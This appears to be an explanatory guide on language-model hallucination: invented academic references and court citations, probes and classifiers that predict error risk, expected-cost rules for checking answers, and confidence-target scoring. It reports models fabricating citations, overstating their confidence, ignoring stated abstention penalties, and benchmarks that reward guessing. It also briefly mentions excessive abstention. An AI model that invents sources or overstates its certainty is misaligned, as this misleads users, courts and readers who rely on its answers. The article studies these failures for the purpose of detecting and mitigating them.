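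Zhao and colleagues estimate a total of 146,932 invented references in 2025 across the four collections. This is a projection, because their data stopped in August and they assumed the trend would continue to the end of the year. It is probably too low as a count of all false references, since it covers only titles that don't exist and the four collections hold only part of the scientific literature.

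The excess can't be traced to individual references, and causes other than language models could have contributed. But it was larger in fields and papers whose wording suggested heavier use of AI, which supports the researchers' interpretation. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references among many good ones, so a reader can't assume a reference is real just because the others in the list are.

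Peer review doesn't reliably remove reference errors. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references and found that 85% of those references were still there. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not thoroughly check references, and 39 of 94 researchers admitted to copying reference data without checking it.

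Copying also spreads errors that people made without AI. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for an article on AugMix, a method for training image classifiers. The mistake probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. Agreement among papers is weak evidence that a reference is correct if they all copied it from the same source.

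### Invented court cases

Court citations, like academic references, follow a standard form. For example, 171 F.4th 920 (6th Cir. 2026) refers to a decision of the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit that starts on page 920 of volume 171 in the fourth series of the *Federal Reporter*. A model can easily produce a citation in this form without knowing of any such decision.

In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) studied which cases models get wrong by asking four models of that period specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

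Models made more errors on rarer cases. They did best on Supreme Court cases, worse on those from the appeals courts, and worst on those from the district courts, where federal trials take place. They also made fewer errors on prominent cases, meaning those central to the network of citations between decisions. A leading Supreme Court case appears in textbooks, newspapers and later judgments, while few people besides the parties may ever discuss a routine district court ruling.

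Most of these questions were about real cases, so the percentages don't show how often a model invents a case when asked for one. The models are also long out of date. The ranking of the courts is more likely than the error rates to still hold, because there is still far more text about prominent cases than about obscure ones.

Courts continue to find invented cases in filings. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material. On 12 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the company Vaquill, which took the numbers from the database's page. An earlier version of the page had listed 1,455. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people who represented themselves.

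A filing enters the database only after someone notices the problem and a court addresses it in a decision, so the count leaves out other filings with invented citations. Charlotin also includes some decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. The growth may partly reflect judges and opponents checking filings more carefully. Nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without such errors, so we can't calculate the risk for a single filing from the database.

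### Checking a reference field by field

A reference needs to be checked for whether the work exists, whether the details match, and whether the work supports the claim. A court rule quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) covers the first two by requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

**Does the work exist?** The reader can search for the full title in a scholarly index such as Google Scholar or PubMed, or in a library catalogue if it is a book. If that fails, the reader can follow Linardon and colleagues, who searched for the authors, tried other databases, and finally looked through the cited volume and issue of the journal. The last step is especially useful because a journal's table of contents shows what is on the cited pages. For a US court case, the reader can look up the citation and docket number in court records,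 many of which are free on CourtListener, a website run by the Free Law Project.

The reader needs to find the work itself, or at least its page on the publisher's or court's website, because a search result doesn't prove that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that appear in other papers' reference lists but can't be linked to any real publication. When a court criticises a lawyer for inventing a case, its judgment may include the case's name, so a web search for that name can lead to a genuine court document.

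Failing to find a work doesn't prove that it is invented. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 references from published papers as suspicious. Sixteen assistants searched by hand for a month and established that 1,301 were valid and another 490 pointed to non-academic sources such as websites. Still, nobody should cite a work until someone has found it.

Asking a model whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for this search. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked whether each one was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE did better than chance, scoring 56% by calling 94 of the 100 references invalid.

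Scores this far below chance are strange, possibly because unusable replies were counted as wrong. The researchers also turned on web search through an outside service, which may not have given the models their full search tools. The result is weak evidence about current models that can open a publisher's page, but it is a good reason not to accept "yes, this paper exists" without evidence.

Agreement between models is a more useful sign. In Naser's test, 16.5% of titles that only one model gave matched a database entry, compared with 87% of titles that two models gave. Repeating a request to the same model also helped, since real references tend to recur while invented ones vary. Both checks can help someone decide which references to look up first, but they favour famous papers, and a genuine but obscure paper may appear only once.

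The reader should first check whether the author, year and journal match, since this is the quickest way to spot a different paper. The reader should then open the DOI and compare the title on the page with the title in the reference. A working link alone is weak evidence that a reference is real. In Linardon and colleagues' test, 64% of the invented references that came with a DOI linked to a real but unrelated article.

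In Niimi's marketing example, the author names match one article, the opening of the title matches another, and the journal matches neither. A reference whose parts match different works is almost certainly invented. If everything matches except the issue or page number, the work is real and the reader can correct the error. Exporting the whole reference from the publisher is safer than asking the model to try again. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against records from bibliographic databases, the share that were fully correct rose from 51% to 78%.

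Checking whether the work says what the answer claims takes the longest, because the reader has to open the work and find the passage. An abstract may be enough to confirm a study's main result, but not a particular figure or a quotation. For a court case, the reader should also check that the passage is the court's own reasoning, not its summary of one side's argument, and that no later court has overruled the decision.

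People are tempted to skip this step once they know the reference is real. Brinsa (2026) gives an example in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants told the court that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and legal principles. The lawyer responsible admitted to revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. It removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but still misdescribed the decisions it cited.

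## Tools that score a question before it is answered

A person can judge a question's risk from how rare the fact is and how the question is worded. Researchers have also built programs that score this risk before the model writes anything. A company could use the score to send risky questions to a web search, a stronger model or an employee, and let the model answer the rest from memory.

### What the score estimates

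A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, therefore define the risk of a question as the probability of a wrong answer, averaged over all the answers the model might give:

risk(x) = Σ P(a | x) × wrong(a).

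Here x is the question, P(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and wrong(a) is 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose a model gives the right year for some event 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over a dozen wrong years. The risk is 60%, but a test that looked only at the most likely answer would classify the question as safe, because that answer is the right year.

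There are too many possible answers to add up, so researchers estimate the risk by having the model answer several times and counting the errors. Their grading rules usually count an abstention as an error, because it doesn't contain the right answer. Most of these tools therefore predict whether the model will fail to answer correctly, which includes abstaining as well as hallucinating.

### Predicting from the text of the question

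The simplest tools use only the question's text. One is HalluciBot, which Watson, Cho and Srishankar (2025) describe in *Is There No Such Thing as a Bad Question?* It was an earlier project by the J.P. Morgan team that later studied vague questions. To label each question, the team had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword it and answer all six versions, much the same procedure as in the later study. HalluciBot's labels counted a question as "risky" if even one of the six answers was wrong, while the later study required four wrong answers. The team then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, to predict the label from the original question and a tag for its format (multiple choice, open, or with a passage to read).

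The finished classifier outputs the probability that at least one of six answers would be wrong, which is much higher than the risk of a single answer being wrong. If a model is wrong 20% of the time on each version, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in six is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%.

HalluciBot labeled 69.5% of the test questions correctly. That is a modest result, because labeling every question risky would have been right 59% of the time. It had an F1 score of 76.0%, which combines the share of flagged questions that were risky with the share of risky questions that were flagged. Labeling every question risky would have scored 74%.

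Multiple-choice questions made up 94% of the test set, so the result is weak evidence about open-ended questions, where a model can invent more. Watson and colleagues also report 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions reworded with HalluciBot's guidance, but they counted a question as correct if any one of several attempts was right.

### Predicting from the model's activations

Other tools use the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At the end of a question, these numbers contain information about the question's subject and perhaps about whether the model can recall the answer. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations to predict whether the answer will be wrong.

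An early example is *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, by Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024). They had Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, respond to prompts for 15 kinds of task, including answering questions, summarising and translating. They compared each response with a reference using three automatic measures, and labelled it good if all three were favourable and hallucinated if all three were unfavourable. Mixed cases, which are probably the hardest to predict, got no label.

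The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted the label correctly 84% of the time on average. It did much worse on tasks it hadn't been trained on. After training on translation, it was correct on only 38% of question-answering prompts, which is worse than chance.

Ji and colleagues also tried to predict Llama 2's errors from the activations of a different model, Mistral 7B. On question answering, this was 81% accurate, compared with 83% using Llama 2's own activations. Much of the signal evidently isn't specific to Llama 2. It could come from the type of question, or from facts that both models tend to get wrong because they were trained on similar text.

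Miftakhova and Zaytsev changed both the labels and the probe. They had the model answer each training question ten times and used the share of wrong answers as the label, which they call a soft target. A question with three wrong answers gets 0.3 instead of a plain "right" or "wrong". Their probe also uses the activations at every token of the prompt, not just the last, and learns which tokens matter most:

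αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ)

risk = σ(w·Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ + b)

Here hⱼ is the activations at token j, and αⱼ is that token's weight. Training sets q, w and b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

Across five small open models, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on SQuAD, 0.73 on Natural Questions and 0.65 on HotpotQA. The soft targets contributed 2 to 3 points of that. A similar probe applied to the finished answer reached 0.82, 0.73 and 0.72, so waiting for the answer helped on two of the three sets. Every question came with a passage to read, so most errors probably came from misreading it. The results may not carry over to rare facts that a model has to recall from memory.

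### Measuring confidence without an answer

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score called Internal Confidence. Unlike probes, it needs no checked answers for training. Software adds an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the model can answer the question accurately. It then calculates how probable "Yes" is compared with "No", without having the model write a reply. It does this at each layer of the model for the last few tokens of the prompt, and averages the results, giving most weight to the final layers and tokens.

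On TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.65, 0.69 and 0.72 for three models with between 3.8 and 14 billion parameters. On science questions, its AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.63. Its main advantage is speed. On maths problems it took 0.3 seconds per question, while methods that first generate answers took between 10 and 181 seconds. The best of those methods had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.69 compared with 0.67 for Internal Confidence.

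### Comparing the tools

Results from different papers are hard to compare, because the models, questions and grading rules all differ. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made a fairer comparison by testing three methods on the same questions and the same six open models:

- The text-only method turned each question into a list of 3,072 numbers with an OpenAI program that represents meaning, then trained a simple classifier on them.
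- The probe averaged the activations for questions the model had answered correctly, did the same for those it had got wrong, and scored new questions by which average they were closer to.
- The third method asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100%.

The researchers trained the first two methods only on TriviaQA. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models.

| Test questions | Text only | Probe | Stated confidence |
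|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| School maths problems | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The text-only classifier beat the probe on familiar questions for five of the six models, but the probe did better in 17 of 18 comparisons on the three new sets of factual questions. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that the text-only classifier missed. The probe needed only about 160 training questions to get good results.

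The probe may partly detect how famous the subject is. For one model, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, also scored very high, but the model's answer for his birth year was off by ten. Similarly, a familiar name can make a model answer when it should abstain.

The next table puts the main tools side by side. The ranges cover the different models in each study.

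| Tool | Test questions | Result | Needs open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluciBot | Mostly multiple-choice | 69.5% accuracy | No |
| Text-only classifier (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | TriviaQA | AUROC 0.76 to 0.85 | No |
| Probe (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | TriviaQA | AUROC 0.73 to 0.83 | Yes |
| Probe (Ji and colleagues) | Question-answering tasks | 83% accuracy | Yes |
| Internal Confidence | TriviaQA | AUROC 0.65 to 0.72 | Yes |
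| Soft-target attention probe | Natural Questions, with passages | AUROC 0.66 to 0.82 | Yes |

The last column matters most to an ordinary user. Only someone who can run the model on their own computers can read its activations. The companies behind Claude, GPT-6 and Gemini could build probes for their own models, but their customers can't. A text-only classifier works with any model if the user collects and checks enough of its answers to train one.

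None of these studies tested a current leading model, and the reasoning such models do before answering may make prediction harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that with heavy reasoning, a linear probe for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.64. A small neural network trained on the activations reached 0.76, so the signal was still present but harder to extract.

### Does the signal come from the model or the question?

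Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, argue that much of the reported success of probes has little to do with a model's knowledge of itself. For example, if a model does well on science and badly on history, a classifier can predict the model's errors fairly well just by telling science questions from history questions. But it can't tell which historical facts the model has stored, and it will be of little use on a new subject such as law.

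The format of a question can provide a similar shortcut. On a test called Mintaka, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of those that asked for a number. A classifier can use this difference to help predict whether an answer will be correct, without any information about the facts.

Some shortcuts come from faulty answer keys. In the ParaRel test, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he was also a mathematician. Right answers to such questions often count as wrong, so a classifier can gain points by predicting an error for any question about someone's field of work.

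To measure how much these shortcuts contribute, Seo and colleagues assume that a probe's score is roughly the sum of two parts:

A(question and model) ≈ A(question) + A(model).

A stands for a measure of success such as AUROC. They estimate the first part, which they call the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE), in three steps:

1. They train a probe on Llama's activations to predict whether Llama will answer correctly. Its AUROC is the left-hand side.
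2. They put the same questions through sBERT, a program that represents the meaning of a sentence, and train a similar classifier on its output to predict whether Llama will answer correctly. The AUROC of this second classifier is the AQE.
3. They subtract the AQE from the probe's AUROC and attribute what remains to the model's knowledge of itself.

The reason for the second step is that sBERT's output contains no information about Llama. With 22.7 million parameters, sBERT is also too small to have stored many facts, but it can easily recognise a question's subject and format.

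The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. In the rows marked "new subjects", the training and test questions came from different subject areas. The Explain test consists of requests to describe a person, place or other topic.

| Test | Question only (AQE) | Probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 6 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 13 |
| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and number questions | 0.641 | 0.757 | 12 |
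| The same, new subjects | 0.616 | 0.728 | 11 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 7 |

The ParaRel results are the strongest evidence for the objection. The probe's AUROC was 0.888, but a classifier with no access to Llama got 0.826. Since guessing gives 0.5, the question alone accounted for about 84% of the probe's advantage over guessing. On new subjects, the probe's AUROC fell by 18 points.

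The subtraction is only a rough guide, because AUROC scores don't add up. On ParaRel, the question alone already gives 0.826, which leaves a probe little room to do better, so the small difference may understate what the activations contribute. The subtraction may also overstate the model's part. Questions about obscure people are riskier for almost any model, so obscurity is a property of the question. But sBERT has stored too little information to identify obscure people, so the subtraction may count that signal as Llama's self-knowledge.

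Seo and colleagues also tested a simpler signal, which was how much probability the model gave to its top candidates for the first token when told to answer in one word. Its AUROC on ParaRel was only 0.69, but rose to 0.73 on new subjects, where it beat the probe. It did less well on Explain, where a good answer is several sentences long.

Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) also found that probes lose accuracy on new questions. In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, they trained probes for Google's Gemma 3 4B on nine collections of medical questions and five of reading questions. When they moved probes from one medical collection to another, their average AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.56. Between reading collections, it fell from 0.76 to 0.71. Probes trained on medical questions did no better than guessing on reading questions, and vice versa.

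Training the probe on eight medical collections at once, with only 250 of the 2,560 available activations, raised its AUROC on the ninth to 0.69. Choosing the 250 at random gave nearly the same result (0.68), so most of the benefit came from giving the probe fewer activations to overfit.

The same study also gives evidence against the strongest form of the objection. On the reading questions, a classifier that used only the words of the prompt had an AUROC of about 0.55 on unseen collections, while the probes reached 0.76 to 0.81. Word counts are a cruder method than sBERT, but such a large gap is hard to explain by question-side shortcuts alone.

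### When a shortcut is good enough

Seo and colleagues wanted to find out whether models have self-knowledge, and shortcuts are a flaw for that purpose. But a user who only wants to know which answers to check can use a signal from any source, as long as it works on their own questions.

Information about the question can predict errors very well if a user's mix of questions is stable. In the medical test questions of Jafar and colleagues, Gemma's error rate ranged from 6% in two collections of patients' questions to 72% in one based on exam questions. Ranking all 1,170 questions only by the collection they came from gives an AUROC of about 0.80, calculated from the published counts. This is slightly optimistic because the ranking uses error rates from the same questions. Still, a user with that mix of questions could learn a lot about the risk of error from each question's source, without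 any software.

This kind of signal works only while the conditions that produced it hold. If the user starts asking about a new subject, the old error rates may not apply. A new model may be good at questions the old one got wrong. A shortcut that comes from a faulty answer key is useless even when the mix of questions stays the same, because it predicts grading mistakes rather than wrong answers.

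### Making an error table

Anyone who often asks one model similar questions can build a small version of these tools in a spreadsheet:

1. Choose 200 answered questions at random from real use. Picking the answers that looked suspicious would make the error rate too high. Leave out abstentions, but count them separately.
2. Sort the questions into four or five types without looking at the answers. The types should depend only on what the user knows in advance, such as whether the question asks for a figure or concerns a little-known person.
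3. Check every answer against a source outside the model, and record whether it was right. Also record the model, its settings, and whether it searched the web.
4. Calculate the wrong-answer share for each type, with an interval to show how uncertain it is.

A standard choice for small samples is the 95% Wilson interval. If p is the wrong-answer share and n is the number of answers, its two ends are

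(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Free online calculators will do the sum. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Type of question | Answers | Wrong | Wrong-answer share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General background | 70 | 2 | 3% | 1% to 10% |
| Dates and figures | 60 | 6 | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Little-known people and firms | 40 | 10 | 25% | 14% to 40% |
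| References | 30 | 9 | 30% | 17% to 48% |
| All | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 9% to 19% |

This user can be confident that references are riskier than general background, because the two intervals don't overlap. The order of the last two types is uncertain, since their intervals overlap almost completely. It is better not to use many types, because with 20 types of ten questions each, nearly all the intervals would be too wide to be useful. Even a type with no errors in 30 answers could have a true error rate of up to about 11%.

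The table gives an average for each type, so it can't show which questions within a type are riskier. A question about the founding date of a famous company and one about the founding date of a family business both count as "dates and figures". A sensible first refinement is to split a large type by the subject's popularity, for example by whether the subject has a Wikipedia article.

The user should repeat the check on a smaller sample whenever the model, its settings or the mix of questions changes. Suppose 9 of 30 answers about dates and figures are wrong after an update. That is 30%, compared with 10% before, and a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The user should then stop relying on the old rate for dates and figures and check more of the new model's answers.

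## Deciding which answers to check

Some risky answers aren't worth checking because little depends on them. If a user wants the year a song came out to settle a friendly argument, a 30% chance of error probably doesn't justify ten minutes of searching. If the answer is going into a contract, a 2% chance may justify a much longer search. The decision depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do, how much time or money the check takes, and how reliable the check is.

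### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, c the cost of the check (including the user's time), and d the probability that the check catches an error if there is one.

Someone who uses the answer unchecked has an expected loss of pL. Someone who checks it pays c for certain and still loses L if the answer is wrong and the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + p(1 − d)L. Checking is cheaper when

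c + p(1 − d)L < pL, which simplifies to p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check costs 5 dollars and catches 90% of errors, and a mistake would cost 500 dollars. (The dollar amounts, risks and catch rates in this section's examples are illustrative.) The check breaks even when the risk of a mistake is p = 5 / (0.9 × 500) = 1/90, or about 1.1%. At a 10% risk, the 5-dollar check prevents an expected loss of 45 dollars. At a 0.5% risk, it prevents an expected loss of only 2.25 dollars, so it isn't worth making.

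The best starting point for p is the share of wrong answers for that type of question in the user's own error table. A rough estimate is often enough, since the user only needs to know whether p is above or below the break-even point. For example, this check is justified whether the risk is 17% or 48%.

The rule also shows when to stop checking. Suppose 1,000 answers each have a 10% risk of being wrong. The check catches 90 of the 100 wrong answers, leaving 10 among the remaining 910, a risk of just under 1.1%. A second 5-dollar check would cost slightly more than it saved even if it caught 90% of these errors, and it would probably catch fewer, because a similar check has already missed them.

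L should include only the extra harm of acting on a false answer, because a user who catches the error still has to find the right answer or do without it. A check can reject a true answer, for example when a search fails to find a real but obscure paper, so c should include the expected harm of such false alarms.

If the harm is hard to put in dollars, the user can instead calculate the break-even loss, c / (p × d). For a reference with a 30% risk of being false and a 2-dollar check that catches 80% of errors, this is about 8 dollars. The check is worth making if a false reference would do more harm than losing 8 dollars.

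### Sorting eight answers

Most users can choose how thoroughly to check an answer. Suppose a quick check, such as one look-up, costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, while a full check, such as reading the original source and finding a second one, costs $20 and catches 98%.

The quick check saves more than it costs when the expected loss, pL, is above $2.50 (2 / 0.8). The full check costs $18 more and catches another 18% of errors, so it is the better choice when pL is above $100. The table applies these thresholds to eight answers from a model that has not searched the web.

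| Answer and its use | Risk | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dante's birthplace, for a pub quiz | 0.1% | $10 | $0.01 | Use |
| Why bread dough rises, out of curiosity | 1% | $5 | $0.05 | Use |
| Dante's guild, for a school handout | 5% | $100 | $5 | Check quickly |
| The year a small firm was founded, for a sales email | 25% | $40 | $10 | Check quickly |
| A reference for a student essay | 30% | $50 | $15 | Check quickly |
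| A software package for a company's server | 3% | $20,000 | $600 | Check fully |
| A case for a court filing | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 | Check fully |
| A child's dose of a medicine whose leaflet is in the box | – | – | – | Do not ask the model |

The essay reference is ten times as likely to be wrong as the software package, but the package needs the more thorough check. The package would need that check at any risk above 0.5%, so the user doesn't have to know whether the 3% estimate is accurate.

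The dose is different because reading the leaflet is both the check and the quickest way to get the answer. Asking the model first only adds a step and a chance that the user won't read the leaflet. The details of Dante's loan are similar if the user can check them only in the edition of documents that contains them. A model is most useful when its answer is much easier to check than to find. For example, it can suggest a half-remembered book title that the user then looks up in a catalogue.

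### Confidence targets

The same reasoning can determine when a model should answer or abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, t, to the instructions for each test question. They would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

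q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so answering beats abstaining only above the stated target. The penalties for some common targets are:

| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |

The first version of the paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75. Under the paper's formula, a penalty of 2 corresponds to t = 2/3.

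Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the principle to a 1970 paper by Chow. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering when confidence is above 50%. For the user with the 5-dollar check, an answer is safe to use unchecked only if its risk of being wrong is below 1/90, which corresponds to a confidence target of 89/90 and a penalty of 89 points.

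Ordinary right-or-wrong scoring doesn't penalise wrong answers, so guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues compare a model that abstains whenever it is unsure with an otherwise identical model that always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher, although it is worse for anyone who relies on its answers. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will favour those that guess.

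Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale could still rank an abstention below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. They therefore want confidence targets in the main tests that developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence beside them. They also want each test's instructions to state the target. Otherwise, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains may each be right for a different penalty for wrong answers, and no single model can be best.

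### Does stating a target change the answers?

Most of the evidence suggests that models don't reliably follow stated confidence targets. If they did, a user could write "answer only if you are 99% sure" and check far fewer answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 leading models of the time on maths, medical and science questions, with stated penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers. With a penalty of 100, answering improves the expected score only above 99% confidence. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

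Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also found that penalties from 0.1 to 100 had almost no effect on abstention. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer didn't help. The researchers then counted an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the limit for that penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, where always abstaining scores 0.

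None of the ten models scored above 0, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. Their stated confidence was much too high. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, gave an average confidence of 85%, and its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 74 points.

In a later test by Kalai and colleagues, which Moon summarises, four leading models abstained more often as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstains. Moon also cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the target was only 10%, so models can be too cautious as well.

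Moon's own experiment separates the effect of the target from the effect of offering abstention as a reply. It used 12 versions of four small open models and 500 short questions. With a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When the prompt also told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than a percentage point with that instruction, and slightly reduced it without the instruction.

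The extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no target. This supports the advice to allow "unknown" as an entry in a form, at least for small models. Asking for a brief reply, however, cut abstention from 20% to 9%.

The models abstained so often that they gave few correct answers. With the "I abstain" line and a target of 0.5, they answered only about 7 questions in 100 and got roughly 6 right. Moon also tried software that collected an answer to every question, asked the model whether each answer was correct, and adjusted the model's confidence using questions with known answers. When the software kept only answers above the 0.5 target, it kept about 46 in 100, of which roughly 33 were right and 13 wrong. It did badly when Moon adjusted the confidence on ordinary trivia and then used the same adjustment on a set with many obscure subjects, where at a target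 of 0.75 it scored worse than abstaining every time.

Training is more promising than prompting. Mohamadi and colleagues trained small models with a fixed penalty for wrong answers. On a set of maths problems, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstentions rose from almost zero to 34%. They needed a separate model for each penalty, because a single model trained on several penalties responded only weakly to the penalty stated in the prompt.

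He, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* why earlier attempts to train a single model for all confidence targets failed. In a common training method, the model answers the same question several times. Software then subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the scores are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the spread is 1, so the adjusted scores are 1 and −1. If the penalty is 9, the scores are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the spread is 5, so the adjusted scores are again 1 and −1. The division cancels the difference between the penalties, so the model can't learn from them that some errors are worse than others.

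He and colleagues removed the division and limited the largest penalties to keep training stable. When they raised the target in the prompt from 0.1 to 0.9, their 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but its accuracy was still about 9 points below the 90% requested.

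A stated target is therefore no substitute for checking, especially when a mistake would be serious. An abstention can still be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained more often when its internal confidence was lower, even without a stated target. An answer from a model that could have abstained may be somewhat safer, but the user still can't tell whether the risk of error is 10% or 1%.

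### How people decide whether to check

People don't usually calculate an expected loss before trusting an answer. They may go by how sure it sounds, though the evidence that wording matters is fairly limited. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…" made people less likely to accept wrong answers and better at judging what was correct. Confident wording therefore probably makes people more willing to believe an answer. Its effect on checking is uncertain, because the study found no clear evidence that phrases expressing doubt made people open sources more often.

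Do and Geyer of IBM Research tested other ways of showing doubt in a study of 148 IBM employees. Each participant played a journalist and read four biographies that ChatGPT had written about little-known people, in which an average of 43% of the atomic claims were false. Each biography linked to the person's Wikipedia page, which participants could treat as accurate. They then had to judge whether a statement about the person was correct.

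The researchers showed each of five groups of participants the doubtful content in a different form. One group saw the original text, while another saw it with the false parts highlighted in orange. The "blurred" version replaced false details with vaguer, true ones, such as "another country in the 1950s" instead of "Paris in 1950".

| Version of the biography | Trust in the system (1 to 5) | Correct judgments | Opened the link |
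|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.2 | 78% | 58% |
| False parts highlighted | 3.2 | 66% | 37% |
| True parts highlighted | 3.3 | 78% | 60% |
| False parts removed | 3.9 | 86% | 59% |
| False parts blurred | 3.9 | 90% | 56% |

The two groups whose text had the false parts removed or blurred trusted the system more than the other three groups did. They also judged more statements correctly than the group that saw the false parts highlighted, but their lead over the group that saw the original text could be due to chance.

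Participants who saw the false parts highlighted opened the link least often, although the differences in link use were not statistically significant. Perhaps some of them took the highlighting to mean that someone had already checked the text. Even participants who saw the original text did not open the link for about four in ten biographies, though it was one click away and the instructions warned that mistakes could damage their reputation as journalists.

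The experiment gave hiding doubtful content an advantage it wouldn't have in real software. People had labelled every claim as true or false beforehand, so the removed and blurred versions contained no known errors and deserved more trust. Real software would miss some false claims, and readers might trust those more because the rest of the text looked accurate. Participants also judged false statements taken from the original biographies, which the groups with removed or blurred text had never read as fact. An earlier study by Do and colleagues found that colour-coding every phrase by its likely accuracy increased trust, so how software highlights text may matter too.

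It helps to decide before reading an answer whether to check it, because neither confident wording nor a feeling of trust is a reliable guide. The user already knows the question, the likely harm from an error and the effort a check would take. A rule such as "look up every reference before it goes into a document" also makes it harder to skip the check because an answer sounds convincing.

### Checking too little and checking too much

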